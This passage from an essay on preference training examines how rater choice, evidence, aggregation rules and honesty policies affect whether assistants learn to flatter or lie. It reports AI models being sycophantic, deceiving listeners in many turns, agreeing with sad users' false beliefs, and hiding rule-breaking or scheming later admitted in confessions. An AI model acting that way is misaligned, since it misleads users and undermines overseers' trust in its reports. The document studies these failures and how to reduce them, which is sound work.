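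Neither a reward gap nor the preference records behind it show whether the raters knew that an answer was false. In the baker's example, 55 of every 100 raters chose the praise. Suppose a company now shows the raters her accounts. If 15 of the 55 had missed the problem with the rent and change their minds, support for the praise falls to 40 percent, and training at β = 5 reduces praise from 30 percent of replies to about 5 percent. If all 55 knew that the plan was weak and wanted to encourage her anyway, their choices stay the same, and the trained assistant still praises the plan 54 percent of the time.

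## Choosing and instructing raters

A company that trains an assistant on approval has to decide who rates the answers, whose conversations they rate, what factual information they get, what question they are asked, and how to combine their judgments. Each choice can affect how likely the training is to reward a false answer. Most of the evidence comes from research on fact-checking and on the coding of political texts, where people judge what is true or what a text means, not which answer to reward.

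### Raters' politics

Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer (2017), in *The Impact of Party Cues on Manual Coding of Political Texts*, gave ten coders 200 statements on immigration from Austrian election manifestos. They randomly varied the party label on each statement, and some statements had no label. Coders were 22 percentage points more likely to call a statement favourable to immigration if it had the Green Party's label than if it had none. The far-right Freedom Party's label had the opposite effect, according to a reanalysis by Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024) in *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*. The original abstract words this second result differently, but the reanalysis is clear. The labels of the two centrist parties made no difference.

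The coders seem to have used the labels to interpret ambiguous statements, more from guessing than from loyalty. A company can easily fix this by hiding the label. When raters only need to judge the crime figure, it could remove any sign of the user's politics from the conversation. Switching to AI raters would not solve the problem. Vallejo Vera and Driggers repeated the experiment with four older models from OpenAI and Meta, and the Green label affected them about twice as much as it affected people.

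Evidence is mixed on whether raters' politics affect their ratings. *High Risk of Political Bias in Black Box Emotion Inference Models* (2024) cites experiments in which coders' ideology and political knowledge affected how they judged political positions. Martel (2024) cites evidence that people in community fact-checking systems flag the other side's posts more often and rate their own side's fact-checks more highly. But *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) found no sign that crowd workers overrated the truth of statements from the party they favoured. Volunteers can choose which posts to flag, which may explain part of the difference. A company can remove that choice by assigning conversations to raters at random.

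Hiring only raters with weak political views could exclude the best-informed people. *Political motives help rather than hinder crowdsourced fact-checking* argues that a person can be strongly motivated by both politics and accuracy, and that politically motivated people may often be more accurate.

A politically balanced panel lets raters' biases offset each other. For *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (2021), Allen, Arechar and colleagues asked 1,128 Americans to rate the headlines and opening sentences of 207 articles that Facebook had flagged for checking. When raters also saw the publisher's name, balanced groups of just eight people agreed with professional fact-checkers about as well as the professionals agreed with each other. However, in another team's tests, described in Tech Policy Press' *A modest ox examining two approaches to testing crowdsourced fact checking*,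 the best crowds came close to a single professional but did not match one.

### Balance on each issue

A panel with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans can still be lopsided on a particular issue. Stray and colleagues found that opinions on trade unions and the death penalty were only weakly related to the general divide between liberals and conservatives, and that many people held a mix of liberal and conservative positions. If, hypothetically, 60 percent of the Democrats and 80 percent of the Republicans on an evenly split panel supported the death penalty, supporters would make up 70 percent of the panel. That is the same majority that rewarded the inflated crime figure in the example with two political camps.

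To prevent this, a company can ask every rater a standard question about each issue, such as "Should abortion be legal?", and recruit equal numbers from each side. If an issue has more than two sides, Stray and colleagues suggest grouping people by their opinions and including every group above a certain size.

The main difficulty is recruitment. For *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments* (2021), Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues wanted equal numbers of ratings from liberals, moderates and conservatives, but they found more liberals than conservatives. The typical conservative therefore had to rate more articles and had more influence as a result. Balancing raters on dozens of issues at once would be harder still.

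Balancing the rater pool also doesn't correct a preference that all sides share. If 55 percent of Democrats and 55 percent of Republicans prefer the false praise for the bakery plan, any mix of the two groups will prefer it by 55 to 45. Kind lies usually have no group opposed to them, so a company has to address them through the information it gives raters and the questions it asks.

### The same rater on another day

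Raters may also judge differently depending on their state of mind. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons of AI answers after three days and preferred the same answer only 68 percent of the time. Random changes of mind mostly cancel out over many ratings, but changes in the same direction do not.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stressful work could cause such a common shift. Raters who spend weeks reading about abuse or suicide might start to prefer answers that give immediate, unconditional comfort. In one of their examples, strained raters supply 20 percent of the ratings, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose a certain kind of answer. That kind of answer's overall share of the votes rises by 0.20 × 0.15, or 3 points. If the vote was evenly split before, this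 creates a reward gap of about 0.12. If the baker's assistant started out praising her plan 30 percent of the time, this gap would raise the rate to 44 percent at β = 5.

Hiring more raters under the same conditions would not remove the shift. Shared conditions would also make the ratings less informative than the same number of independent ratings. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and their judgments are correlated at 0.1 within each group, they provide about as much information as 48 independent raters.

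All these numbers are illustrative. Researchers have documented psychological strain among content moderators, but Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have no direct evidence that such strain affects preference ratings. They make five predictions and describe an audit of AI answers, but have not yet collected data. Testing the most direct prediction, that raters' preference for unconditional validation grows as they see more distressing material, requires records that only companies hold. The audit could find an unusually comforting style in a model's answers but could not show that strained raters caused it. Shorter shifts and better support would be reasonable precautions anyway, for the raters' sake.

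### Users or strangers

A company can let users judge their own conversations or give the conversations to strangers. The clearest hint that this choice matters comes from Bhattacharjee and colleagues. Their strongest evidence that raters prefer agreement with mistaken moral claims came from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers to their own questions. The preference was absent in Community Alignment. They suggest that people in Chatbot Arena may choose what they personally like, while those in Community Alignment may think more about values. When users made unsupported claims about themselves, raters in Community Alignment even favoured less agreeable answers by 7.7 points.

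A strict rubric cannot explain this difference, because *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduced Community Alignment, reports that the raters were told to follow their own opinions. But nobody assigned the same conversations to both kinds of rater, so the difference could come from the questions, the answers or the people. A fair test would randomly assign each conversation to its user or a stranger for rating.

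Strangers have no stake in the bakery, but they know less about what the baker wanted and may still sympathise with her. It would be sensible for users to judge whether an answer was clear and useful, and for strangers to judge whether it was accurate. Companies would have to pay for two sets of ratings and get users' permission to show their conversations to strangers.

### Evidence before judgment

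Resnick and colleagues tested how requiring raters to look at evidence affects their judgments. They randomly assigned crowd workers to one of three procedures for rating how misleading news articles were, on a scale from 1 to 7. The first group only read the article. The second also searched for evidence and submitted the best link they found. The third read links that the second group had found, including the most popular ones among liberals, moderates and conservatives. Four journalists rated the same articles for comparison.

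| | Article only | Own search | Links from others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between liberals' and conservatives' average ratings | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| The same, for political articles in one of the two collections | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Raters needed to match one journalist | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Raters needed to match three journalists | more than 54 | 16 | more than 54 |

Evidence reduced political disagreement and made the ratings more accurate, measured against the journalists' opinions. The researchers paid 50 cents for a rating without research and a dollar for one with research, but fewer ratings with research were needed to match one journalist, so the total cost was about $4 either way. Part of the benefit may have come from selection, because more people dropped out or failed the entry test when they had to search. In the other collection of articles, evidence hardly changed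 political agreement.

These results seem to conflict with the experiments in which people who researched an AI model's answer became more confident in it even when it was wrong. Those people had read the model's reasoning first, which may have influenced how they interpreted what they found. A company could therefore show raters the official crime statistics before they see either answer. This order seems promising, but these studies did not test it.

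Resnick and colleagues measured whether people detected misleading articles, not whether they approved of them, so their results do not show that evidence would sway a rater who knowingly prefers a falsehood.

### Asking about truth separately

Companies often ask raters which answer is better, leaving them to decide how much truth matters. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), one group of people gave answers overall scores, and another group marked errors in the same answers. Refusing to answer lowered the overall score most. Factual errors and inconsistencies lowered it much less, so an answer with a false crime figure could still get a high score.

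Adding a question about accuracy is not enough if raters answer it from their general impression. The same study found that people had difficulty separating some kinds of error from an answer's overall quality, much as Stray and colleagues found that ratings of approval and fairness moved together. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) warns that even experts sometimes take shortcuts when judging citations, and recommends clear rubrics and tools that display the relevant passages.

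Asking raters more specific questions may help. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) recommends replacing broad terms such as "honest" with concrete criteria and examples, and warns that raters who must answer when they are unsure may express no real preference. Balagopalan, Hadfield and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, found that people labelled the same things differently depending on whether they were asked about facts or about a rule. In the case of a dress code, for example, models trained on descriptions of the clothes found more violations than models trained on people's judgments of whether someone had broken the code, according to Community Jameel's *Algorithms are making important decisions. What could possibly go wrong?*

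This suggests asking raters "Does the answer give a different figure from the official statistics?" instead of "Is the answer dishonest?" A partisan who excuses the inflated figure can sincerely say the answer isn't dishonest, but can't sincerely deny that the figures differ. For the bakery plan, raters could be asked whether the answer mentions that the rent exceeds the expected sales. Someone would have to write such questions for each prompt, which takes time and expertise.

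*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) tried a more general checklist. Three people, two of whom co-wrote the paper, read 48 conversations and judged whether the user had given a cue, whether the answer had shifted towards it, and whether the answer was worse as a result. Their final verdicts agreed in 86 percent of pairwise comparisons. This small pilot showed that people can apply the checklist fairly consistently, but it did not show that using the checklist makes them less fond of flattery.

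A company could use these questions to disqualify any answer that fails the truth check, however many raters like it. If 55 of 100 raters prefer the inflated crime figure, they may all still prefer it after the check, but the reward model no longer learns from their preference. A strict rule would also reject a thorough answer over a trivial mistake, so the company would need to decide which errors matter. The check works only if the people doing it report honestly, since a rater who wants the falsehood to win can tick "accurate". The company can catch some dishonest raters by including questions to which it already knows the answer.

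These studies provide some evidence for ways to detect falsehoods and to limit the weight given to approval, but none shows that guidelines, expertise or separate scores make people less willing to reward a statement they know is false.

### Averaging or approval from both sides

The simplest way to combine ratings is to average them. Stray and colleagues propose a rule that requires approval from both sides. It first discards any answer if another one does better with one side and at least as well with the other. Of the remaining answers, it chooses the one that both sides approve of most equally. A related rule, maximin, chooses the answer with the highest approval from whichever side likes it less. On Stray and colleagues' data, the two rules led to similar choices.

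The next table compares averaging with maximin for four answers about crime, using invented approval scores from 0 to 1.

| Answer | Partisan's side | Other side | Average, equal sides | Average, 70% from the partisan's side | Lower of the two scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime rose by 30 percent (false) | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Crime fell slightly (true) | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
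| The statistics are disputed (vague) | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Ours is the safest state in the country (false) | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.78 |

Without the last answer, averaging over a balanced panel narrowly selects the truth, while averaging over the lopsided panel selects the inflated figure. Maximin selects the vague answer with either panel, because it doesn't depend on how many people each side has. Maximin therefore protects against a one-sided panel, but it also lets a small group block an unwelcome truth. When the last answer is included, it wins under every rule because both sides like to hear that their state is safe. A kind lie that both sides preferred would win for the same reason.

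Agreement between opponents therefore does not prove accuracy. In Resnick and colleagues' experiment, liberals and conservatives agreed most when they read the same links, but large panels matched the journalists better when each person searched alone. Shared evidence may have led people to make the same mistakes. But some contact between camps can help. In *Interactive Crowdsourcing to Fact-check Politicians*, people judged 20 political statements and could revise their judgments after seeing other people's. Their accuracy improved relative to a control group only if the people whose judgments they saw were politically mixed.

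Checking answers for truth before combining the ratings would remove both false answers in the table. It should also remove the vague one if nobody seriously disputes the statistics. If raters still dislike the answer that gives only the true figure, the company can add answers that give the same figure and acknowledge why people worry about crime.

### A mirrored test for raters

A company could also test whether a prospective rater holds both sides to the same standard. The procedure proposed below borrows from Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer the idea of changing the party while keeping the text the same. No published study seems to have screened raters this way.

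The candidate reads that an assistant told a user that crime had risen by 30 percent in a state since the Democrats took office there. Official statistics printed alongside show that it fell by 3 percent. The candidate is also told that the assistant gave the correct figure when nobody's politics were apparent. The candidate rates the answer from 0 (acceptable) to 10 (completely unacceptable). Some days later, among other tasks, the candidate rates the same falsehood about a state where the Republicans took office. The bias score is the candidate's rating of the falsehood that favours the other side minus their rating of the one that favours their own.

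| Candidate | Falsehood favours own side | Falsehood favours other side | Bias score | Average condemnation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4 | 9 | 5 | 6.5 |
| Ben | 8 | 9 | 1 | 8.5 |
| Carl | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Ben is the best choice of the three. Ana condemns the falsehood much more when it helps her opponents. Carl is even-handed, but only because he hardly minds either falsehood, so the company has to look at the average as well. A real hiring test would need several pairs on different issues, because a single pair would be too unreliable. It would also need separate questions about kind lies, which have no opposing version to compare.

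The cut-off should not be too strict. Galak and Critcher found partisan leniency on both sides, so a company that accepted only raters who showed none might have few left. It could instead give biased raters less weight on the issues where they are biased. Before doing either, it should check whether the score predicts how people choose between true and false answers in ordinary rating work.

### Gaming, privacy and the developer's values

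Once candidates know about the mirrored test, they can pass by giving both versions the same high score. Many have a reason to do so, since people who want to be trusted will claim to value honesty more than they do. Hiding new pairs in the ordinary work would make this harder, because a rater would have to stay even-handed all the time. Organised groups could also try to place their members on a panel. Allen and colleagues point out that this is harder when a company invites raters at random than when anyone can volunteer.

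Both the test and issue-by-issue balance require the company to know people's political opinions, and those people could be harmed if the data leaked or an employer misused it. The company could let an outside body hold the answers and pass on only each rater's assigned side and weight. But complete anonymity would prevent other checks, such as whether a rater's judgments drift under stress, because they require linking that person's ratings over time.

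Critics could object, with some reason, that screening replaces the public's values with the developer's. A company that rejects Carl has decided that honesty matters more than he thinks it does. It also decides which statements count as known falsehoods, and many people distrust the usual authorities. Allen and colleagues cite a survey in which 70 percent of Republicans and half of all Americans considered fact-checkers biased. In their own experiment, people who preferred the Democratic Party agreed with fact-checkers more, so a company that hired the raters who agreed most with fact-checkers could end up with a panel that leans left.

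The mirrored test reduces this risk by comparing each candidate only with themselves. If one side still fails it more often, the company should recruit more people from that side until the panel is balanced, and publish the test and the pass rates so outsiders can judge whether the test is fair. It should also use screened panels only for questions with checkable answers. Whether to tax carbon, for example, is a question of values, and someone who would fail the mirrored test has as much right as anyone else to a say in how an assistant discusses it.

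## Honesty rules and training that does not depend on approval

Even a carefully chosen panel of raters may prefer a kind lie. A company can instead decide in advance to forbid its assistant from telling such lies, and reward honesty by some measure other than raters' approval. Anthropic has set out its rules for its Claude models in a constitution, and OpenAI has done so for the models behind ChatGPT in the Model Spec.

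### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) relies mostly on judgment. The company wants Claude to understand its situation well enough to work out sensible rules itself. Honesty is close to an exception. It is not one of the constitution's hard constraints, which are the few things Claude must never do, but Anthropic wants it to work in nearly the same way. Mowshowitz, in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, quotes a passage acknowledging that many people accept white lies, such as telling someone that you love a gift you dislike, and then stating that "Claude should not even tell white lies of this kind."

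In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its rules around five values. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists them as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Care includes following relevant social norms, which can conflict with honesty because they sometimes call for a polite lie.

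OpenAI also gives each rule a level of authority. Under the 2025 version of the Spec, both users and the developers who build products on its models can override a "user-level" rule only by saying so explicitly (OpenAI, 2025). Mowshowitz noted in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* that an earlier version had "Do not lie" and "Don't be sycophantic" at this level. User-level rules can still be explicitly overridden in the new version, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. OpenAI has therefore treated honesty as a strong default, while Anthropic's ban on white lies is nearly fixed.

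The companies are closer on flattery. Anthropic tells Claude not to flatter people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI's model should not tell people what it thinks they want to hear. In the new Spec, OpenAI also criticises a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and asks its model to consider how a user might respond to facts they have overlooked. The model may raise those facts but should leave the decision to the user. With the bakery plan, it would point out the rent and let the baker decide about the lease.

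OpenAI's model can take a side on politics when a user asks it to, but should otherwise approach political questions objectively. Anthropic wants Claude to be even-handed without pretending that the evidence is balanced when it is not. Under either set of rules, the model should tell the partisan that crime has fallen slightly.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Public judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| White lies | Forbidden, almost without exception | Truthful by default | Two thirds of Levine's observers preferred a lie when the truth was painful and useless |
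| Flattery | Forbidden | The model should not say what it thinks people want to hear | Cheng's participants rated advice higher when it endorsed their conduct |
| Political facts | Even-handed, without false balance | Objective unless the user asks for one side | Galak and Critcher's participants were more lenient about false policy claims from their own side |

Both companies' rules are stricter than these judgments, but some of what people say they want is at least as strict. Most people in the experiment with the two cooks chose the honest taster for themselves, and PRISM respondents mentioned truthfulness more than any other quality. The rules resemble what people look for in a future adviser more than what they approve of in a single answer.

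Writing a rule doesn't ensure that a model follows it. OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) reports that later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s on OpenAI's tests of how well its models follow the Spec. Willison, a software developer and blogger, quotes Anthropic's research on conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. Claude was sycophantic in 38 percent of those about spirituality and 25 percent of those about relationships, higher rates than in other areas. Honesty is most likely to hurt on these subjects, and no official statistics can show who is right.

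### The argument for a strict rule

People tell white lies every day without much harm, so a stricter rule for assistants needs a reason. One reason is that assistants talk to so many people. ChatGPT had over 700 million weekly users by mid-2025, a figure cited in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025). If it told one benevolent lie a week to one user in a hundred, it would tell over 7 million a week. Helpful lies would also help millions, so scale alone doesn't justify a stricter rule. But an assistant that misjudges when to lie can repeat the same mistake in every similar conversation, whereas people's mistakes vary from person to person.

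Each lie can also make the assistant's true statements less useful. Suppose that 40 percent of the business plans users submit are strong, and that the assistant praises all of these. If it never praises a weak plan, its praise is completely reliable. If it also praises 30 percent of the weak ones, the chance that a praised plan is strong falls to 69 percent:

0.40 / (0.40 + 0.60 × 0.30) = 0.69

People with strong plans lose too, because they can no longer rely on the assistant's praise. Levine and Schweitzer's Rely-or-Verify game supports this, since benevolent lies made people less willing to take someone's word. Users who don't know that the assistant lies will keep trusting its praise and act on it, even though it is less reliable.

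If an assistant lied only when the truth was painful and useless, people could still rely on its verdicts on business plans. This rule would do less damage to trust than allowing kind lies in general, but the damage would be concentrated where people most need comfort. Suppose a widow asks whether her husband would have lived if she had called an ambulance sooner. If the true answer is no, hearing it could be a great relief. But if she knows that the assistant lies about things nobody can change, she has no reason to believe that answer.

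Users also cannot check an assistant's motives. Unlike a friend, the company behind it may profit from flattery. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) commits the company not to optimise for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site", but a user can't tell from a conversation whether it has kept this promise. If the rules allowed kind lies, a company could defend almost any flattery as kindness. A strict rule against lying is easier for outsiders to enforce, because they can ask for an assessment of the same plan with and without mentioning the owner's hopes, and investigate if the two clearly contradict each other.

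These arguments support a strict default better than an absolute ban. They are strongest against letting the assistant decide by itself, mid-conversation, that someone is better off deceived, and weaker against an exception that somebody else has considered and approved beforehand.

### When a benevolent lie may be justified

Dementia care is probably the best case for an exception. Maria, the woman with Alzheimer's disease in Rosero and colleagues' story, gains nothing from hearing that her husband is dead. She will also soon forget the robot's answer, so it is unlikely to affect her trust in the robot's other statements.

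An honest assistant could first ask Maria about her husband or comfort her without answering the question. Saying "He isn't here at the moment" would be literally true, but it would deceive her as much as "He'll be home soon" because it suggests that he is alive. A rule that bans only false statements would not protect her from deception.

If Maria keeps asking and the truth causes her severe distress, a lie may be the kinder answer. Her doctors and family could agree in advance on what the assistant may say, and record each time it says it. The permission should cover only that subject, because a care home could otherwise use the same excuse to have the assistant tell residents that a nurse is coming when none is.

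A user's own request is another good reason for flexibility. Before a meeting with investors, the baker might say, "Just tell me I'll be brilliant, whatever you think." She knows what she has asked for, so the encouragement hardly deceives her. The case is harder if someone tells the assistant to praise all their writing and forgets the instruction a month later, because they may then believe the praise. Regular reminders would help, as would letting the permission expire. A user also can't consent on behalf of others, so the baker can't authorise the assistant to deceive her investors.

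Local customs might also justify some flexibility, although polite formulas that everyone understands need no exception. But an assistant can't safely infer from a user's country that they would welcome a false assessment of their work. They may have turned to it because their friends are too polite to be frank. OpenAI's 2025 Spec says that localisation in the company's own products should never override rules above the weakest level, except to comply with the law. This would stop OpenAI from giving a whole country a looser version of a user-level rule against lying.

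### Tact, silence and fiction

People find white lies appealing partly because they mistakenly think the only alternative is bluntness. An assistant has several ways to answer the baker.

| Reply to the baker | Type of reply | Does it deceive her? |
|---|---|---|
| "Your plan is strong." | Lie | Yes |
| "Your recipes are excellent and the street is busy." | Misleading truth, if it leaves out the rent | Yes |
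| "Your recipes are excellent, but the rent is more than your expected sales. Shall we look for a cheaper place?" | Tact | No |
| "I'd rather not judge the finances. An accountant could check them." | Open silence | No |
| "'A brilliant plan!' cried the investor." | Fiction that she asked for | No |

If the assistant openly declines to judge plans only when they are weak, users will learn that a refusal means a weak plan. It can keep its opinion private only if it also declines to judge some strong plans.

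Anthropic applies its honesty rules to sincere statements, so a character's line in a story the user requested doesn't count as a lie, and neither does a persuasive essay the user asked for. This depends on a shared understanding that the statements aren't sincere, which can end in the middle of a conversation. If a user has been chatting with an invented companion and then seriously asks whether it loves them, an answer in character could deceive them.

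### Rewarding correct answers

The simplest alternative to approval is to check an answer against a known fact. For the crime question, software could compare the assistant's figure with the official statistics, regardless of how much the partisan liked it.

The reward should also make it worthwhile to admit ignorance. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs 3. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score for answering is:

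*p* − 3(1 − *p*) = 4*p* − 3

Answering has a positive expected score only if the model is more than 75 percent sure, so below that threshold it does better to admit that it doesn't know. If wrong answers carried no penalty, guessing would always be at least as good as admitting ignorance.

This method rewards accuracy, which is not quite the same as honesty, because it penalizes honest mistakes and may not penalize true statements that mislead. Accuracy on test questions also may not carry over to conversations with opinionated users. In Yang and colleagues' study of open models, OLMo 3's tendency to side with the user grew most during a stage that rewarded answers a computer could check. A company could address this by including users' false beliefs in some training questions and rewarding the same correct answer whatever the user believes. It would still need another method for judgments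 such as "your plan is strong".

### Written principles applied by a model

For answers that software can't check, a company can give another AI model a set of written principles and have it choose which of two answers follows them better. Anthropic introduced a version of this method, Constitutional AI, in 2022. A model first criticised and rewrote its own answers according to the principles, then compared pairs of answers to produce training data. Crowd workers judged the resulting assistant less harmful than one trained on human judgments of harm. That result concerns harm more than honesty, and it again relies on people's opinions.

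A written principle can forbid kind lies even when every group of raters would prefer them. The company could tell the grading model to reject praise that contradicts the baker's accounts, however charming. But the grader needs access to the accounts, and it must interpret the principle sensibly, unlike the model in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' study that took "social harmony" to mean avoiding corrections. The grader may also have learned from human approval, in which case it could pass some of its bias toward flattery to the assistant.

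### A separate reward for confessing

In December 2025, OpenAI researchers described another approach, which they call confessions. After GPT-5 Thinking gave its main answer, they asked it to report on whether it had followed the letter and spirit of its instructions. A grader rewarded this confession only for its honesty, and the confession did not affect the reward for the main answer.

The separation matters because a model that lost points for admitting a fault would have a reason to hide it. In tests for made-up facts, rule-breaking and scheming, the model often confessed when it had lied or left out a failure in its main answer. Training made the confessions modestly more honest.

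Confessions do little to stop the original lie. An assistant could earn full approval for flattering the baker, then a full reward for admitting it. She would benefit only if the company showed her the confession or used it to block the answer. The method also can't expose a mistake that the model doesn't recognise, and it works only if confessing is easier than inventing an excuse that fools the grader. It may be most useful for identifying which approved answers were lies, which ordinary preference data don't record.

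### Penalising false beliefs in conversation

Abdulhai and colleagues instead reward a model according to what its listener ends up believing. They had AI models hold conversations in four settings. In one, a seller who knows the true features of a house tries to persuade a buyer to view it. The seller might describe a small house as "quite spacious". After each turn, another model estimates the buyer's beliefs, and the researchers measure how far these are from the facts, a distance they call belief misalignment.

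Suppose the rent in the bakery plan exceeds the baker's expected sales, but she thinks there is only a 20 percent chance that it does. By this measure, her belief is 0.8 away from the truth. Praise that lowers her estimate to 10 percent increases the distance to 0.9, while a warning that raises it to 90 percent reduces the distance to 0.1.

An older measure counts only how much the listener's beliefs change, so it would score the honest warning as more deceptive than the praise. Belief misalignment avoids this error. It can also detect true statements that mislead, because it doesn't require any sentence to be false. In the researchers' tests, it matched human judgments of deception better than the other measures.

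Researchers found that models deceived in about 26 percent of turns, even when their goals seemed harmless. Models trained with RLHF deceived in 43 percent of turns on average. The researchers then trained a model over whole conversations, using reinforcement learning with a reward that penalized deception. It deceived 77.6 percent less than other instruction-trained models.

This reward treats a kind lie like a selfish one if both leave the listener with the same false belief, and it lets training discourage lies that nobody dislikes. Unlike the penalty for agreeing with a user's mistakes, it also covers false beliefs that the user never stated.

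The method's main weakness is that someone has to know the truth. The researchers could specify the features of the house, but a company often doesn't know whether a real business will fail. The researchers also modelled the listener mathematically as a naive person who thinks whatever the speaker states is very probably true. A real user might discount a seller's enthusiasm or recognise a story as fiction. The listeners and the judge were AI models, so the reduction in deception may be smaller when the assistant talks to people.

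### Training for warmth

Companies also train assistants to sound friendly, and this can undermine honesty even if nobody rewards a false answer. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) rewrote AI replies from real conversations to be warmer while trying to keep the content the same. They then trained GPT-4o, two versions of Llama, Mistral Small and Qwen on the rewritten replies.

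The researchers tested the original and warm models on general facts, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medical questions. The warm models made more errors on all four, with increases of 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common falsehoods, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general facts. In the paper's summary, the researchers describe increases of 10 to 30 points, but the average in their main analysis is 7.4.

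The difference was larger when users revealed sadness or a false belief.

| What the researchers added to the question | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| An expression of admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
| An expression of emotion | 8.9 |
| An expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

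In one example, a user says they feel down and think the Earth is flat. The original model gently corrects them, while the warm model sympathizes and agrees. A warm model may therefore be least reliable when a user is in distress and most needs a good answer.

The warm models mostly kept their knowledge and skill, scoring about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, although the smallest model's knowledge score fell. Their replies were shorter, but this explained little of the increase in errors. The researchers also trained three of the models on cold, direct versions of the same conversations. Changes in those models' error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall, so training on rewritten conversations did not in itself cause the warm models' additional errors.

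People do something similar when they soften a hard truth to protect a relationship. The models may have learned from human writing that warmth and agreement often go together. They could learn this even if nobody approved a false answer, so checking raters' choices for errors would not be enough to prevent it.

Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warmth and accuracy may not be independent "by default", which leaves open whether better training could combine them. They didn't test a model trained for both. A next experiment could train a model on warm replies that firmly correct a sad user's false belief, and also reward it for accuracy. Users might accept such corrections, because Sharma and colleagues found that people usually preferred an informative correction to a persuasive flattering answer. But Naveed and Fain told their frank assistant to be respectful, and users still found it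 less respectful than the others. A company would have to test whether users experience a correction as kind. All five models in the warmth study date from 2024, so newer training may have reduced the problem.

### Whether honest assistants lose users

Companies may hesitate to enforce honesty if they expect users to leave. The experiments with flattering assistants give them some reason to worry, but those experiments measured stated intentions and satisfaction, not which product people would still pay for after a year.

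Discovering deception can also drive people away. Many people in Zhan and colleagues' survey used ChatGPT less after it misled them, though the survey had no comparison group that used an honest assistant.

A company could measure how honesty affects retention by randomly giving new users either its usual assistant or a more honest one that is equally capable and warm. After several months, it could compare how many people in each group were still using the assistant and how many had relied on a false answer. A company with millions of subscribers could detect even a small difference.

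After withdrawing the flattering GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would revise its use of feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". This should help with lies whose consequences become obvious. The baker may be delighted with the praise today but furious once she can't pay the rent. It should help less with falsehoods that users like and may never discover. The partisan could remain satisfied with his wrong crime figure for years.

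Competition has the same limitation. In the 2025 Spec, OpenAI gave developers broad freedom partly because it expected those who restrict users too much to lose business, but users have little reason to leave a product whose falsehoods they enjoy and never detect. If honesty does drive users away, a company that enforces it alone among its competitors could send some of its users to a more flattering assistant.
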